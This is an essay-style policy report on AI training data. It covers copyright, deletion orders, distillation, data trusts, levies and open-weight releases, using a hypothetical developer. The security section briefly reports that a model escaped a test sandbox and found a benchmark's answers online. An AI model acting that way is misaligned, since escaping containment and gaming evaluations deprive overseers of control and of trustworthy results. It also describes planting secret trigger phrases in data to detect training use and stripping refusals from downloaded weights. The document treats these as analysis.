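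American judges have rejected the claim that a model is an illegal adaptation of everything in its training data, but they have not yet decided whether it contains copies of works it has memorised. Lemley and Cooper expect them to find a copy only where someone can easily extract the work. Lemley has represented AI developers in several of these cases, including *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, though he had no clients when the article appeared. Lemley and Cooper call this predicted result unsatisfying as policy. A model could contain a copy of a famous novel but not of an obscure one, so authors whose work is already widespread would gain the most. New extraction methods could also make a lawful file infringing without anybody changing its weights.

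### Orders to delete a model

If weights are a copy, an author may be able to have them destroyed. American judges can also order the destruction of articles used to make infringing copies, a category that once meant printing plates and master tapes. An author could argue that a model that regularly produces her book is such an article, even if it isn't a copy. So far authors have obtained much less. The *Bartz* settlement left Anthropic's models intact, and the Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI could in principle comply with the storage order by keeping the weights in another country.

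OpenAI could not simply delete the songs from its models. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* lists filters, licences and retraining as possible ways to comply. A filter stops the software from showing the lyrics but leaves them in the weights, so on the Munich court's reasoning it would not end the infringement. Researchers are also working on unlearning, which means removing a text from a trained model. It is easier to prevent memorisation beforehand. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* describes a technique in which the training program skips some tokens at random, so the model is never trained to predict the full sequence.

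The clearest examples of model deletion come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. In 2021 it acted against Everalbum, whose photo app had promised to delete the pictures of people who closed their accounts. The company had kept the pictures and had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. The settlement required it to delete the photos and the models it had built with them. Similar settlements followed with WW (formerly Weight Watchers) over children's data in 2022, and with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition in 2023. In 2024 the software company Avast had to delete products and algorithms derived from browsing records it had sold. None of these orders concerned a large language model. Because the companies settled, judges had little opportunity to decide how far the FTC's power goes.

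These cases also depended on broken promises and unfair treatment of customers, so they are little help to a blogger whose public page ended up in Fernhill's dataset. The FTC would have a stronger case if Fernhill had trained on its conversations with customers after promising not to.

Deletion is a blunt remedy for a large model. If Fernhill wrongfully obtained 1 per cent of its training data, destroying the weights would also destroy what the model had learned from the other 99 per cent. Deleting Everalbum's models destroyed little that they had learned from other data, and it took away exactly what the company had gained. A judge would have good reason to order Fernhill to pay instead, or to train its next model without the disputed data.

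### Training on a rival's answers

Developers also object to distillation, in which a rival trains on a model's answers without copying its weights. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. Both have also argued in court that they are allowed to train on other people's writing without permission.

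A developer that trains on web pages but forbids rivals to train on its model's answers can defend both positions by pointing to the contract. Its customers accepted its terms, while a company that reads an open web page has usually signed nothing. This is a fair legal distinction, but many websites also have terms that forbid crawling. A developer that thinks its terms of service bind DeepSeek should explain why a news site's terms did not bind its own crawler. It may answer that visiting a page is not agreement, which is often right in law. But by the same argument, a rival could use answers that customers had posted publicly.

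Terms that restrict copying may also conflict with copyright law. In 2024 Judge Alsup dismissed a suit in which X, formerly Twitter, tried to stop the company Bright Data from collecting public posts, partly because he thought X was creating a private copyright system. The case for such a system is even weaker for a model's answers, since most of them probably have no human author and therefore no copyright. Fernhill may have no copyright in its model's answer about the recipe, even though the blogger has one in her page.

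Another defence is that distillation produces a direct substitute. A novelist doesn't sell chatbots, so a chatbot trained on her novels does not replace them, whereas a distilled model competes with the original for the same customers. Similar reasoning defeated ROSS. But it also supports the illustrator, whose clients now use Fernhill's model in place of her, so Fernhill cannot consistently rely on it while dismissing her objection.

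Fraud is a better ground for complaint. Anthropic objects to the fake accounts as well as to the training, and one can condemn the fraud while believing that anyone may learn from published work. Downloading pirated books or disguising a crawler to get past a website's ban on crawlers would be equivalent conduct by a developer. A developer that has done neither can complain of fraud without contradicting itself.

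Unless the rival committed fraud or broke a contract, the two positions are hard to reconcile. If training extracts patterns that nobody owns, a rival that extracts them from Fernhill's answers takes nothing that belongs to Fernhill. If training takes unfair advantage of other people's work, Fernhill did so before the rival. The rival also usually pays for the answers. A start-up that buys 400 million answers at a cent each pays Fernhill $4 million, while Fernhill paid its contributors nothing.

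### How much exclusivity can the developer justify?

The best argument for letting Fernhill keep its weights secret is that training a model costs much more than copying it. If every competitor could run the same file the day after Fernhill finished it, competition would push the price of using the model down towards the cost of the chips and electricity needed to run it. Fernhill could not then recover its training costs, and investors would be reluctant to fund the next model. Secrecy solves this problem without giving Fernhill a full monopoly, because other companies can still train their own models.

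The argument supports exclusivity only for as long as Fernhill needs to recover its costs. Suppose the model cost $1 billion to train and brings in $3 billion a year after running costs and salaries. Fernhill would recover the training cost in four months. If only one model in four succeeds, the successful one also has to cover the failures, so it must earn $4 billion, which takes 16 months. Letting investors double their money extends this to 32 months. Even on these generous assumptions, Fernhill needs less than three years of exclusivity, compared with 15 years for the database right, 20 for a patent, and 95 for an American copyright owned by a company.

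A time limit would be hard to apply to a secret, because secrecy does not expire by itself. Legislators would have to require Fernhill to publish or license the weights after, say, three years. In exchange, they could give it a protection it lacks now, such as a right to stop strangers from using a leaked copy in the meantime. Inventors make a similar exchange when they publish a method to get a patent. The main drawback is that a free three-year-old model might be good enough for many customers, which would reduce what Fernhill could earn from its successor. The limit might have to be longer if models began improving more slowly.

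The other strong argument is that exclusive control helps to prevent misuse. While the weights stay on Fernhill's servers, Fernhill can block a customer who is planning a cyberattack or repair a dangerous fault for every user at once. It loses both abilities once outsiders have the weights. Recovering the cost of a model does not make it safer, so this argument still applies after three years and is a serious objection to automatic publication.

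But preventing misuse requires only that somebody responsible controls the file. A university consortium or a public agency could do that without Fernhill's profits. Preventing misuse also does not justify refusing to let independent researchers test the model under supervision, or charging a clinic whatever it will pay. Fernhill already sells access to millions of strangers, so it evidently considers monitored use safe enough. Legislators could therefore require it to offer access on fair terms, with the same safeguards for everyone, while leaving the weights on its servers.

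## Data trusts, collective licences and public dividends

Fair terms of access would help Fernhill's customers but do little for its contributors, who would still get no money and no say. A contributor can't bargain for either on her own, so under several proposals an institution would bargain for many people at once, or the state would collect payment for them.

### Pooling rights in a private trust

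In English law, a trust arises when one person, the trustee, holds something of value for another, the beneficiary. If a grandmother leaves money in trust for a child, the trustee controls the money but must use it for the child, and a judge can intervene if the trustee does not. In *Bottom-up data Trusts*, the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence propose applying this arrangement to personal data. People would pool their data rights and appoint independent trustees to use them.

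The rights would come mainly from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people see their data, move some of it and, in some cases, have it erased. Few people use these rights. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a study in which some large organisations had never received an access request, although the right had existed for more than fifteen years. Their proposal does not depend on whether data can be property, because trustees can hold almost any kind of right. A solicitor who keeps a client's money in a bank account, for instance, holds only a claim against the bank.

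Suppose two million of Fernhill's customers join a trust whose terms allow their conversations to be used for medical research but not for advertising. The trustees could request copies of all the conversations and offer them to a university. They could also threaten to move every member's history to a rival unless Fernhill stopped using it to target advertisements. Fernhill could ignore that threat from one customer, but probably not from two million.

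Trustees owe their members undivided loyalty, which is stricter than the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. They may draw a salary but may not profit from the trust, and if a member sues, they must show that they acted in the members' interest. Delacroix and Lawrence therefore reject proposals to make the companies that hold the data its trustees. They compare such a company to a doctor who earns a commission on the drugs she prescribes. Fernhill's directors would face the same conflict because they also answer to shareholders.

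Delacroix and Lawrence want many trusts with different terms, so that one member can choose the highest payment and another the strictest privacy. A member could switch trusts, and her old trustees would have her data moved or erased. Leaving is harder when the data concerns several people, as when a smart speaker records a whole household. Delacroix and Lawrence let each trust set its own rules for such cases. Leaving also doesn't undo what a model has already learned from a member's data.

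The main legal obstacle to data trusts is that the GDPR lets people authorise a nonprofit body to bring complaints for them but does not provide for handing over their rights of access, portability and erasure. Delacroix and Lawrence think national legislators could allow this. They also expect few people to join, especially among those who know least about data collection. One remedy would be to enrol everyone in a default trust, as some countries do with pensions, though they warn that this is paternalistic and would need an easy way to opt out.

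Since the GDPR covers only personal data, such a trust could do a lot for Fernhill's customers but little for a cookery blogger. Authors would have to pool their copyrights instead, much as songwriters do through collecting societies such as GEMA.

### Trusts and commons in practice

Few organisations have built a complete data trust. Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021) surveyed 45 people who ran or studied data trust projects. Many projects performed some of a trust's functions but found it hard to perform them all. Its case studies include Driver's Seat, a cooperative of ride-hailing drivers that analysed members' data to help them work more profitably, and MIDATA, a Swiss health data cooperative.

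The best-known failure was in Toronto. In 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a public agency, chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to plan a lakeside district full of sensors. Critics asked who would control the data, and in 2018 the company proposed an independent body to approve data collection in the district. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, resigned as an adviser that October because the body could not force other companies to anonymise data when they collected it. By 2019 Sidewalk was calling the body an "urban data trust", but it was not a trust in the legal sense, so its managers would not have owed residents a trustee's duty of loyalty. Waterfront Toronto rejected the idea that October, and Sidewalk abandoned the project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty during the pandemic. This failure is weak evidence against trusts that members set up themselves,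 because the company that wanted to collect the data had designed this one.

Communities have had more success with data they create on purpose. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked people to record themselves reading aloud in Māori and collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days. It controls who may use the recordings and has refused to hand them to large technology companies. Its position is stronger than an ordinary blogger's because it set the terms before anyone could copy the data.

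A public data commons can also offer material free of charge. In 2025 Harvard's library released nearly a million scanned books, mostly out of copyright, containing about 242 billion tokens, roughly 4 per cent of the size of Olmo 3's main training mix. The collection helps start-ups that cannot afford publishers' licences, but Fernhill may use it too, and nobody receives any payment from it. India's government is trying a more controlled form of sharing. In October 2026 it launched a handbook for a framework through which organisations can share data for AI training while protecting privacy, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026).

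### A public trust for the whole web

The trusts that Delacroix and Lawrence propose depend on people joining. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national trust that would act for the whole public without requiring anyone to join. It would cover the data that commercial developers use to train general-purpose models, whereas Huq's trust would cover personal data in a city or state.

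The trust would work in four steps:

1. It would crawl the web, perhaps starting from Common Crawl, and then clean and document the results.
2. It would add material that crawlers cannot collect, such as posts whose authors opt in, ratings that paid workers give to models' answers, and data that people transfer from companies such as Google and Meta. Chan and colleagues also consider a law that would force those companies to transfer it.
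3. It would license the collection to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. It could also impose conditions, such as regular audits or limits on how fast customers can generate text.
4. It would put the money into public funds, for example to give grants to artists whose work had trained an image generator.

These funds follow the example of Canada's levy on blank cassettes and CDs, which goes to Canadian musicians. Chan and colleagues prefer a royalty to a windfall tax that would apply only after AI had transformed the economy, because developers already have revenue to share. The royalty would also rise as models replaced more paid work.

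Fernhill has its own crawled dataset, so it needs a reason to sign with the trust. Chan and colleagues suggest a law requiring the trust's permission to train commercial models on web data. A voluntary alternative is a label, similar to Fair Trade, for developers that use only the trust's data. Some developers might also sign so that the trust takes on the cost of collection and the legal risk. Only the law seems strong enough to persuade a company like Fernhill. The label works only if enough customers would pay more or switch products for it, which Chan and colleagues admit is uncertain.

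Offering legal safety is also difficult because most web pages carry no licence for reuse. Chan and colleagues want the trust to respect copyright when it crawls, but they also suggest giving it the power to license pages that are not open. It could do both only if the copyright holders agreed or if legislators overrode their right to refuse. In the second case, the trust would be running a compulsory licence.

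### Checking what Fernhill trained on

A developer could sign the contract and secretly train on other data as well. Chan and colleagues therefore propose three technical checks.

To test whether Fernhill used the trust's data, the trust would hide "digital signatures" in it. It might pair an odd phrase about an imaginary lighthouse with a secret answer and plant the pair among millions of pages. A model trained on those pages should give the answer when the trust types in the phrase, and other models should not. The signatures must be hard to find and must not make the model worse. Chan and colleagues do not know whether any method meets all their requirements. Fernhill could also defeat this check by training on both datasets.

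To test whether Fernhill used anything else, the trust would ask it to save copies of the weights during training and record the data used between copies. The trust would then repeat some stretches of training and see whether it arrived at nearly the same weights. Repeating all of a $1 billion training run would cost another $1 billion, but repeating 2 per cent of it would cost about $20 million. The trust would have to guess which stretches to repeat, and nobody has proved that a developer could not fool the test. Fernhill would also have to show its weights to an outsider.

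The last check is whether Fernhill sells the model that the trust examined. The trust could send a digital fingerprint of the approved weights to the company that runs Fernhill's servers, and that company would refuse to run any weights that didn't match. If Fernhill owned its servers, the trust could ask the approved model and the model on sale the same unusual questions and compare their answers.

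Chan and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The trust needs political support and would be expensive to run. A licensed developer might leak the dataset, and small teams could train on the web without anyone noticing. Chan and colleagues care less about small teams because they aim to balance the power of large private developers.

They also recommended in 2023 that the trust be created early, warning that models might come to learn from text written by other models, which would reduce the trust's bargaining power. Olmo 3's use of synthetic text shows that the warning was sound, but developers still need the web. A trust created now would therefore have less bargaining power than one created in 2023, though probably still a lot.

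### Licences without a trust

Collective licensing is older than either kind of trust. A society of authors grants one licence for all its members' works, collects the fee and divides it among them. Songwriters have licensed their music this way for over a century because they cannot negotiate with every café that plays it. In September 2025 the Swedish society STIM began offering AI developers a licence to train on its members' songs.

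Voluntary licences work poorly for a general model because it needs so many of them. In 2024 GEMA proposed that companies offering AI music generators pay 30 per cent of their net income. If rights holders in music, publishing, photography and film each asked Fernhill for the same share, it would owe 120 per cent of its net income. Bloggers and forum users have no society to join. In some Nordic countries, extended collective licensing applies a society's agreement to similar authors who have not joined, unless they opt out.

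A compulsory licence removes copyright owners' right to refuse. Any developer may use their works, and the law entitles the owners to payment. A levy departs further from copyright, since the state collects it from developers and may spend it on things other than royalties.

| Arrangement | Can an author refuse? | Who gets the money? | State of play in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data trust | Yes, by not joining | Members, if the terms provide for it | Pilots and similar cooperatives |
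| Voluntary collective licence | Yes | Members of the society | On offer for music in Sweden |
| Compulsory licence | No | Copyright owners | Proposed in India |
| Levy into a fund | No | Whatever the fund supports | Proposed in the EU |
| Public data trust | Depends on the law that creates it | Public funds | Proposal only |
| Equal dividend | No | Every resident | Alaska pays one from oil wealth |

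### The debate in Europe

The European Parliament called for more voluntary licensing in a non-binding resolution adopted in March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) asks the Commission, which drafts EU laws, to help set up collective licences for each sector, and insists that developers respect an author's refusal. It also asks the Commission to look for a way to pay for past uses, and opposes letting developers train on everything for a flat fee. Open Future's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* (2026) welcomes the movement on remuneration and transparency but says it should be more decisive.

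In its reply to Parliament, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), the European Commission promised only to "explore the need" for new measures on licensing. It then held a consultation from 29 September to 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). The questionnaire still referred to a "potential initiative".

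Germany and ten other EU countries called for new copyright rules in mid-November, according to Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026). By 3 December, Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) counted thirteen European countries that wanted to require AI companies to pay creators.

Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the consultation, asks for a levy that would support open information in general but give individual owners no right to payment. Under a royalty scheme, a Wikipedia editor who had allowed free reuse of her work might get nothing, while a large publisher was paid for its archive. A levy could pay for the servers and software Wikipedia needs, but it would do much less for an illustrator who has lost her clients.

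### India's blanket licence

In a working paper of December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence for all works that a developer has accessed lawfully, with a legal right to royalties for their owners. It rejected both free training and voluntary licensing, as the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) explains. Developers would pay only after launching a commercial product, according to The Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025). This would suit a start-up, which would not need to buy licences before it had any customers. At an assumed rate of 5 per cent, a start-up with $3 million in revenue would owe $150,000.

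In July 2026 a judge in Delhi took a different view of the existing law. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* reports that Justice Amit Bansal refused to stop OpenAI from using the news agency ANI's articles while ANI's lawsuit continued. He held provisionally that the training was fair dealing, an Indian exception similar to fair use, and that developing a model would be "economically unviable" if it required licences from many sources. The second point is a good argument against voluntary licensing but not against the committee's plan, which would replace the many licences with one.

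The ruling weakens the legal basis for royalties, because if training already falls within an exception, legislators would have to create a new right to payment. Scaria (2026) titled his analysis of the Indian proposals *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?*, and a payment that developers owe even for lawful copying does resemble a tax. The committee's second paper, on whether AI-generated work can have copyright, was due by February. It had not appeared by early October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

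### Who should get the $500 million?

If legislators or a public trust charged Fernhill 5 per cent of its $10 billion in revenue, they would collect $500 million a year. Divided equally, the money would give each of the 50 million contributors $10. If it were instead divided among 340 million residents, roughly the population of the United States, each would receive about $1.47.

Locke's labour argument supports paying contributors, but not paying them equally, since some wrote thousands of pages and others a single comment. Suppose a $500 million fund were divided by word count among 50 million contributors. If 1 per cent of them wrote half of the words, those 500,000 people would receive $500 each and the rest about $5. Paying by the word also encourages people to write more, and administrators have to identify authors who used pseudonyms or have died. If it cost $3 to find and pay each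 contributor, administration would take $150 million, or 30 per cent of the fund.

Equal payments to residents fit the idea that the common stock of language and knowledge belongs to everyone. They include people who never wrote online, and a government can add them to existing tax or benefit payments. The usual model is Alaska, which owns the land under its largest oil fields. Since 1976 its constitution has required at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties to go into a permanent fund, which invests them. Since 1982 Alaska has used the fund's earnings to pay an equal yearly dividend to nearly every resident, which was $1,000 in 2025.

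Alaska first planned to pay people more for each year they had lived in the state, partly to reward past contributions. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the US Supreme Court struck down that plan because it treated newer residents unequally, and the state switched to equal payments. The decision concerned how a state treats its citizens and would not stop a collecting society from paying by contribution.

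An AI dividend is harder to defend than Alaska's because Alaska owned its oil, while no state owns the web or Fernhill's model. A legislature can still tax Fernhill, but residents would then receive the money because legislators voted for it, not because they own anything. Even Alaska's dividend has proved insecure, since the governor cut it by about half in 2016.

The other difference is scale. To pay every American $1,000 a year, the state would need $340 billion, which is 5 per cent of $6.8 trillion in revenue, or the royalties from 680 firms the size of Fernhill. Saving the money first would not raise the payment much. A fund that received $500 million a year for twenty years and earned 4 per cent after inflation would hold about $14.9 billion. Its yearly earnings would be roughly $596 million, or $1.75 per resident. However, these payments could continue after Fernhill went out of business.

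Spending the money on public services avoids splitting it into tiny payments. $500 million would employ 5,000 librarians, translators or teachers for a year at $100,000 each. That sum is also more than twice the yearly budget of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. This use fits well with Leo XIV's call to manage data as a common good and with the rule that a public trustee must spend for a public purpose. The drawback is that officials choose the services, and a resident who never uses them gets nothing.

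Another use, based on the proviso, is to compensate the people whom Fernhill left worse off. Covering the illustrators' $260 million in yearly losses would leave $240 million for other uses. This option does the most for the people with the strongest complaints, but it requires officials to decide who lost what because of AI, which would be slow and open to false claims. Grants to illustrators as a group would be cheaper to run but would match individual losses less accurately.

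None of these schemes would pay most contributors close to the $3,100 per book in the *Bartz* settlement, which is a reason not to think of the money as wages. A $10 cheque makes no real difference to the blogger, but a trust that could refuse to license her work to Fernhill would give her some influence over how it is used.

### Making developers pay

Fernhill has already copied the web, and a trust that controls new licences has no power over the old files. Those files lose value because they contain nothing about this year's news or software. Fernhill also wants new material for its next model, which gives a trust some leverage if the law requires a licence. But if American courts hold that training on public pages is fair use, Fernhill will not need one. A levy on revenue avoids both problems, since Fernhill would owe it regardless of what it copied or when. For copyright owners, the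 European Parliament instead wants courts to presume that a developer used protected works if it has not properly disclosed its training data.

Fernhill might also move its training abroad. The Parliament would apply EU copyright law to any model on the European market, wherever it was trained, and ban models that do not comply. That would extend copyright well beyond its usual territorial limits and invite disputes with other countries. A charge on sales within a country is more conventional. If a country provided 2 per cent of Fernhill's revenue, or $200 million, a 5 per cent charge would cost the company $10 million. Fernhill would probably pay that rather than give up the sales, but it might leave a small country that also required a full list of its training data.

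A more serious risk is that the companies capture a public trust. Chan and colleagues recommend conflict-of-interest rules, disclosure of the board's funding and regular review by independent groups. They want the trust to be as independent of government as a central bank, since ministers might otherwise demand data for the intelligence services or have inconvenient facts removed. They also suggest that the trust keep part of the royalties so that it depends less on public money.

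That suggestion conflicts with the loyalty that Delacroix and Lawrence expect of trustees. If the board's budget rises with Fernhill's sales, the board has a reason to approve licences that the public would want it to refuse. A fixed budget, set by law for ten years at a time, would remove most of that temptation. Members of a private trust can move to another one if the trustees favour Fernhill over them, but a national trust would have no competitor, so the public would need a way to remove its board.

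## Whether publishing weights meets the public's claims

A levy or a data trust could pay Fernhill's contributors and still leave the model on Fernhill's servers. Advocates of openness want developers to publish the weights as well. But developers use "open" for several quite different arrangements, and in some of them they withhold a lot.

### Four kinds of release

Under hosted access, Fernhill keeps the weights file, and its software answers customers' requests over the internet. Fernhill can change the price and terms, and customers lose the model when Fernhill retires it. American labs generally offer their most capable models only this way, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

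Other developers let anyone download the weights but attach a restrictive licence. *Open Language Models* (Lambert 2026) groups the usual conditions into revenue thresholds, branding rules and limits on use. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI published its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it required any business that sells access to hosted models to sign a separate agreement if its group earns more than $20 million in twelve months (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Interconnected, a technology blog, calls that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. Amazon chose a revenue-sharing licence with a list of forbidden uses for its Ergo model in December. *Podcast #21* (Lambert 2026) discusses whether such licences will last, since nobody outside the companies knows how much they earn.

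A permissive licence lets anyone use, change, sell and pass on the weights as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek publishes its models on these terms, and OpenAI and Google do the same with their smaller open models, gpt-oss and Gemma 4. But developers usually keep the training data and much of the code to themselves.

The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, asks for more. Under its definition of open-source AI, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must publish the weights, the complete training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

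The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI does not require developers to publish all their training data. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a developer must share the data it legally can, say where to find public pages and buy data that is for sale, and describe in detail whatever it cannot share, such as medical records. Some people want the definition to require all the data, but the organisation replies that this would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on freely shareable material. Its volunteers judged that Olmo met the definition and that Meta's Llama 2 did not. Few developers try to meet it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the required information about data.

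### What it costs to run a free model

The price of hosted access includes computing power, but anyone who downloads a model has to supply their own. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and the file takes up 1.56 terabytes. All of it has to fit in fast memory for the model to answer at a useful speed. In January 2026, Willison (2026) expected an earlier 595-gigabyte Kimi model to run on two Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, at $10,000 apiece. K3 would need at least four, which would cost $40,000 and would probably answer slowly even for one person.

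Hosted access to K3 costs $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. Suppose the student asks 20 questions a day, each using 1,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, including the model's reasoning. In a 30-day month she uses 600,000 tokens of input and 1.2 million of output, which cost $19.80. The price of the four computers would cover 168 years of that use. A hospital that cannot send its records outside, or a university with thousands of users, might still want its own copy. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27 per cent named the cost of computing and infrastructure as a challenge, more than named any other challenge.

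Smaller models cost less. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, and its most compact version is 626 gigabytes, according to TrustList's *Ergo*. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, so the student would pay $4.20 a month.

Publication mainly means that several companies can offer the student the same model, so she can switch if one closes or raises its price. Willison found seven providers offering K3 on the day Moonshot published the weights, but most charged the same price as Moonshot. The licence may be one reason, since a host that needs Moonshot's agreement cannot freely undercut it. The shared baseline for Locke's proviso includes the assumption that competition among hosts would lower everyone's fees, which is much more likely under a permissive licence than a restrictive one.

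### How far open models trail

Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training K3 further. It offered the model through its own services in October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. By early December, K3.1 Pro was the most capable open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far each open model trails closed ones by counting the days since the release of the first closed model to reach the same score on an index of many tests. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the gap grows every day until a better open model appears. Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

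The gap between open and closed models is wider on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, a May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Amazon (2026) reports a similar contrast for Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the public Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 63.3 and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 65.2. On software tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses and kept out of training, K3.1 Pro scored 58.6 and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. Amazon has an interest in a test on which its own model, Ergo, beats K3.1 Pro, but Ergo also trailed Opus 5.5 by 20 points.

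These comparisons cover only models released to customers, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all hold back the weights of their strongest models. Developers that publish their weights earn little from it. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that open models account for 20 per cent of usage but only 4 per cent of revenue. The supply of free models therefore depends heavily on companies with other reasons to publish. Amazon, for example, sells computing power and designs its own chips, so it gains when customers run free models on its hardware.

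### Consent, access, income and control

Publishing weights goes a long way towards meeting the public's claim to access, but it does little for the other three claims.

| Release | Consent | Access | Income | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | None | At the developer's price, until it withdraws the model | None | None |
| Open weights, restrictive licence | None | A permanent copy, with limits on use or resale | None: large hosts pay the developer | Over one's own copy, within the licence |
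| Open weights, permissive licence | None | A permanent copy for any purpose | None | Over one's own copy |
| Open-source AI | None, but an author can often check whether the developer used her work | A copy, the code and information about the data | None | Over one's own copy, with the means to rebuild it |

Publishing a model's weights leaves a blogger who never agreed to training worse off. A judge can order Fernhill to retrain its model without her pages or to stop selling it, but no order will reach everyone with a copy. An open-source release helps her by listing its sources, so she can check whether her site is among them. But she finds out only after the fact, and other developers can use the same list to find her pages.

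Contributors also gain no income when a developer gives the weights away. Publication may reduce what a levy could collect for them. If competition from free copies cut Fernhill's annual revenue from $10 billion to $4 billion, a 5 per cent levy would raise $200 million a year instead of $500 million. Legislators could recover some of the difference by charging the companies that host the copies. Under a revenue-sharing licence, hosts pay for the model, but the money goes to the developer.

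Of the public's claims, control is the one most likely to be confused with access when weights are published. Anyone who downloads the weights can change her own copy, remove a refusal she dislikes or keep using a version that its maker has abandoned. This helps a customer who would otherwise lose a model she relied on. But the public claimed a collective say in what the model may do, who may use it and when to retire it. Once the weights are public, nobody has that say, including Fernhill and the legislature. In Hohfeld's terms, everyone gains a liberty to run the model and nobody gains a claim against anyone else's use of it. The illustrator's former clients, for example, can generate pictures with it for as long as they like.

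### The security objection

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that in August 2026 Kimi K3 got out of a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and found a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot could train a better successor, but it could not repair or recall the copies of K3 that people had already downloaded.

Misuse of open models is already happening. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to publicly available hacking software and "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers sell access to hosted models without permission, so keeping weights private would not have stopped all of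 these attacks, though a company that discovers a reseller can cut it off. The NCSC added that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses, which suggests that ordinary security measures still work if organisations apply them quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how an open model turned published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, so organisations may have less time to act.

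Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers before publishing it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's hacking ability grew during training, although nobody had set out to teach it, and came from security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. On its own test of exploiting real software flaws, the published version solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the cuts.

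This comparison is valuable because developers rarely publish one, but the reduction in ability was small. The cuts took away 9.5 of the 57 points the model would otherwise have gained over K3, which had solved 33.3 per cent. Most of the ability seems to come with being good at programming, which is what customers want. Somebody with the weights could also try to train the missing ability back in.

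Moonshot does not want open models to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks. Its main defence is that closed models available to customers three months earlier still outperform K3.1 Pro. Moonshot adds that open models also help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Maier points out that outsiders cannot check the comparison, which rests on Moonshot's internal test. The makers of closed models can also watch for attackers and block them, an important difference that the comparison leaves out.

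A comparison with DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash helps Moonshot more. By Moonshot's count, that model scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, so an attacker who could already download it gained little from K3.1 Pro. The security objection is strongest against the first open model to reach a new level of ability and weaker against those that follow. But every later developer can use the same excuse, so the least careful company ends up setting the level for all of them.

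### Scrutiny and the spread of power

Lambert, who helped build the Olmo models, lists scientific progress and the danger of concentrated power among the reasons people want open models. A researcher can test a published model as often as she likes without asking its maker, and be sure nobody has altered it between tests. If Fernhill kept its weights private, it could refuse her an account or change the model before she publishes her results.

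Weights alone allow only part of this scrutiny. With them, the researcher can find that a model gives worse medical advice in one language than in another, but without the data and code she may never learn why. The Open Source Initiative warns that the original developer's choices become the defaults for everyone who builds on its model. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, so one developer's undisclosed choice about its data can spread widely.

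Openness has spread power in some places. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, from a model small enough to run on the phone. No company can raise the price of that model or switch it off. A model this small would also be of little use to a hacker, so the security objection hardly applies to it. The objection applies mainly to the largest models, whose release most directly benefits people who can afford the chips to run them.

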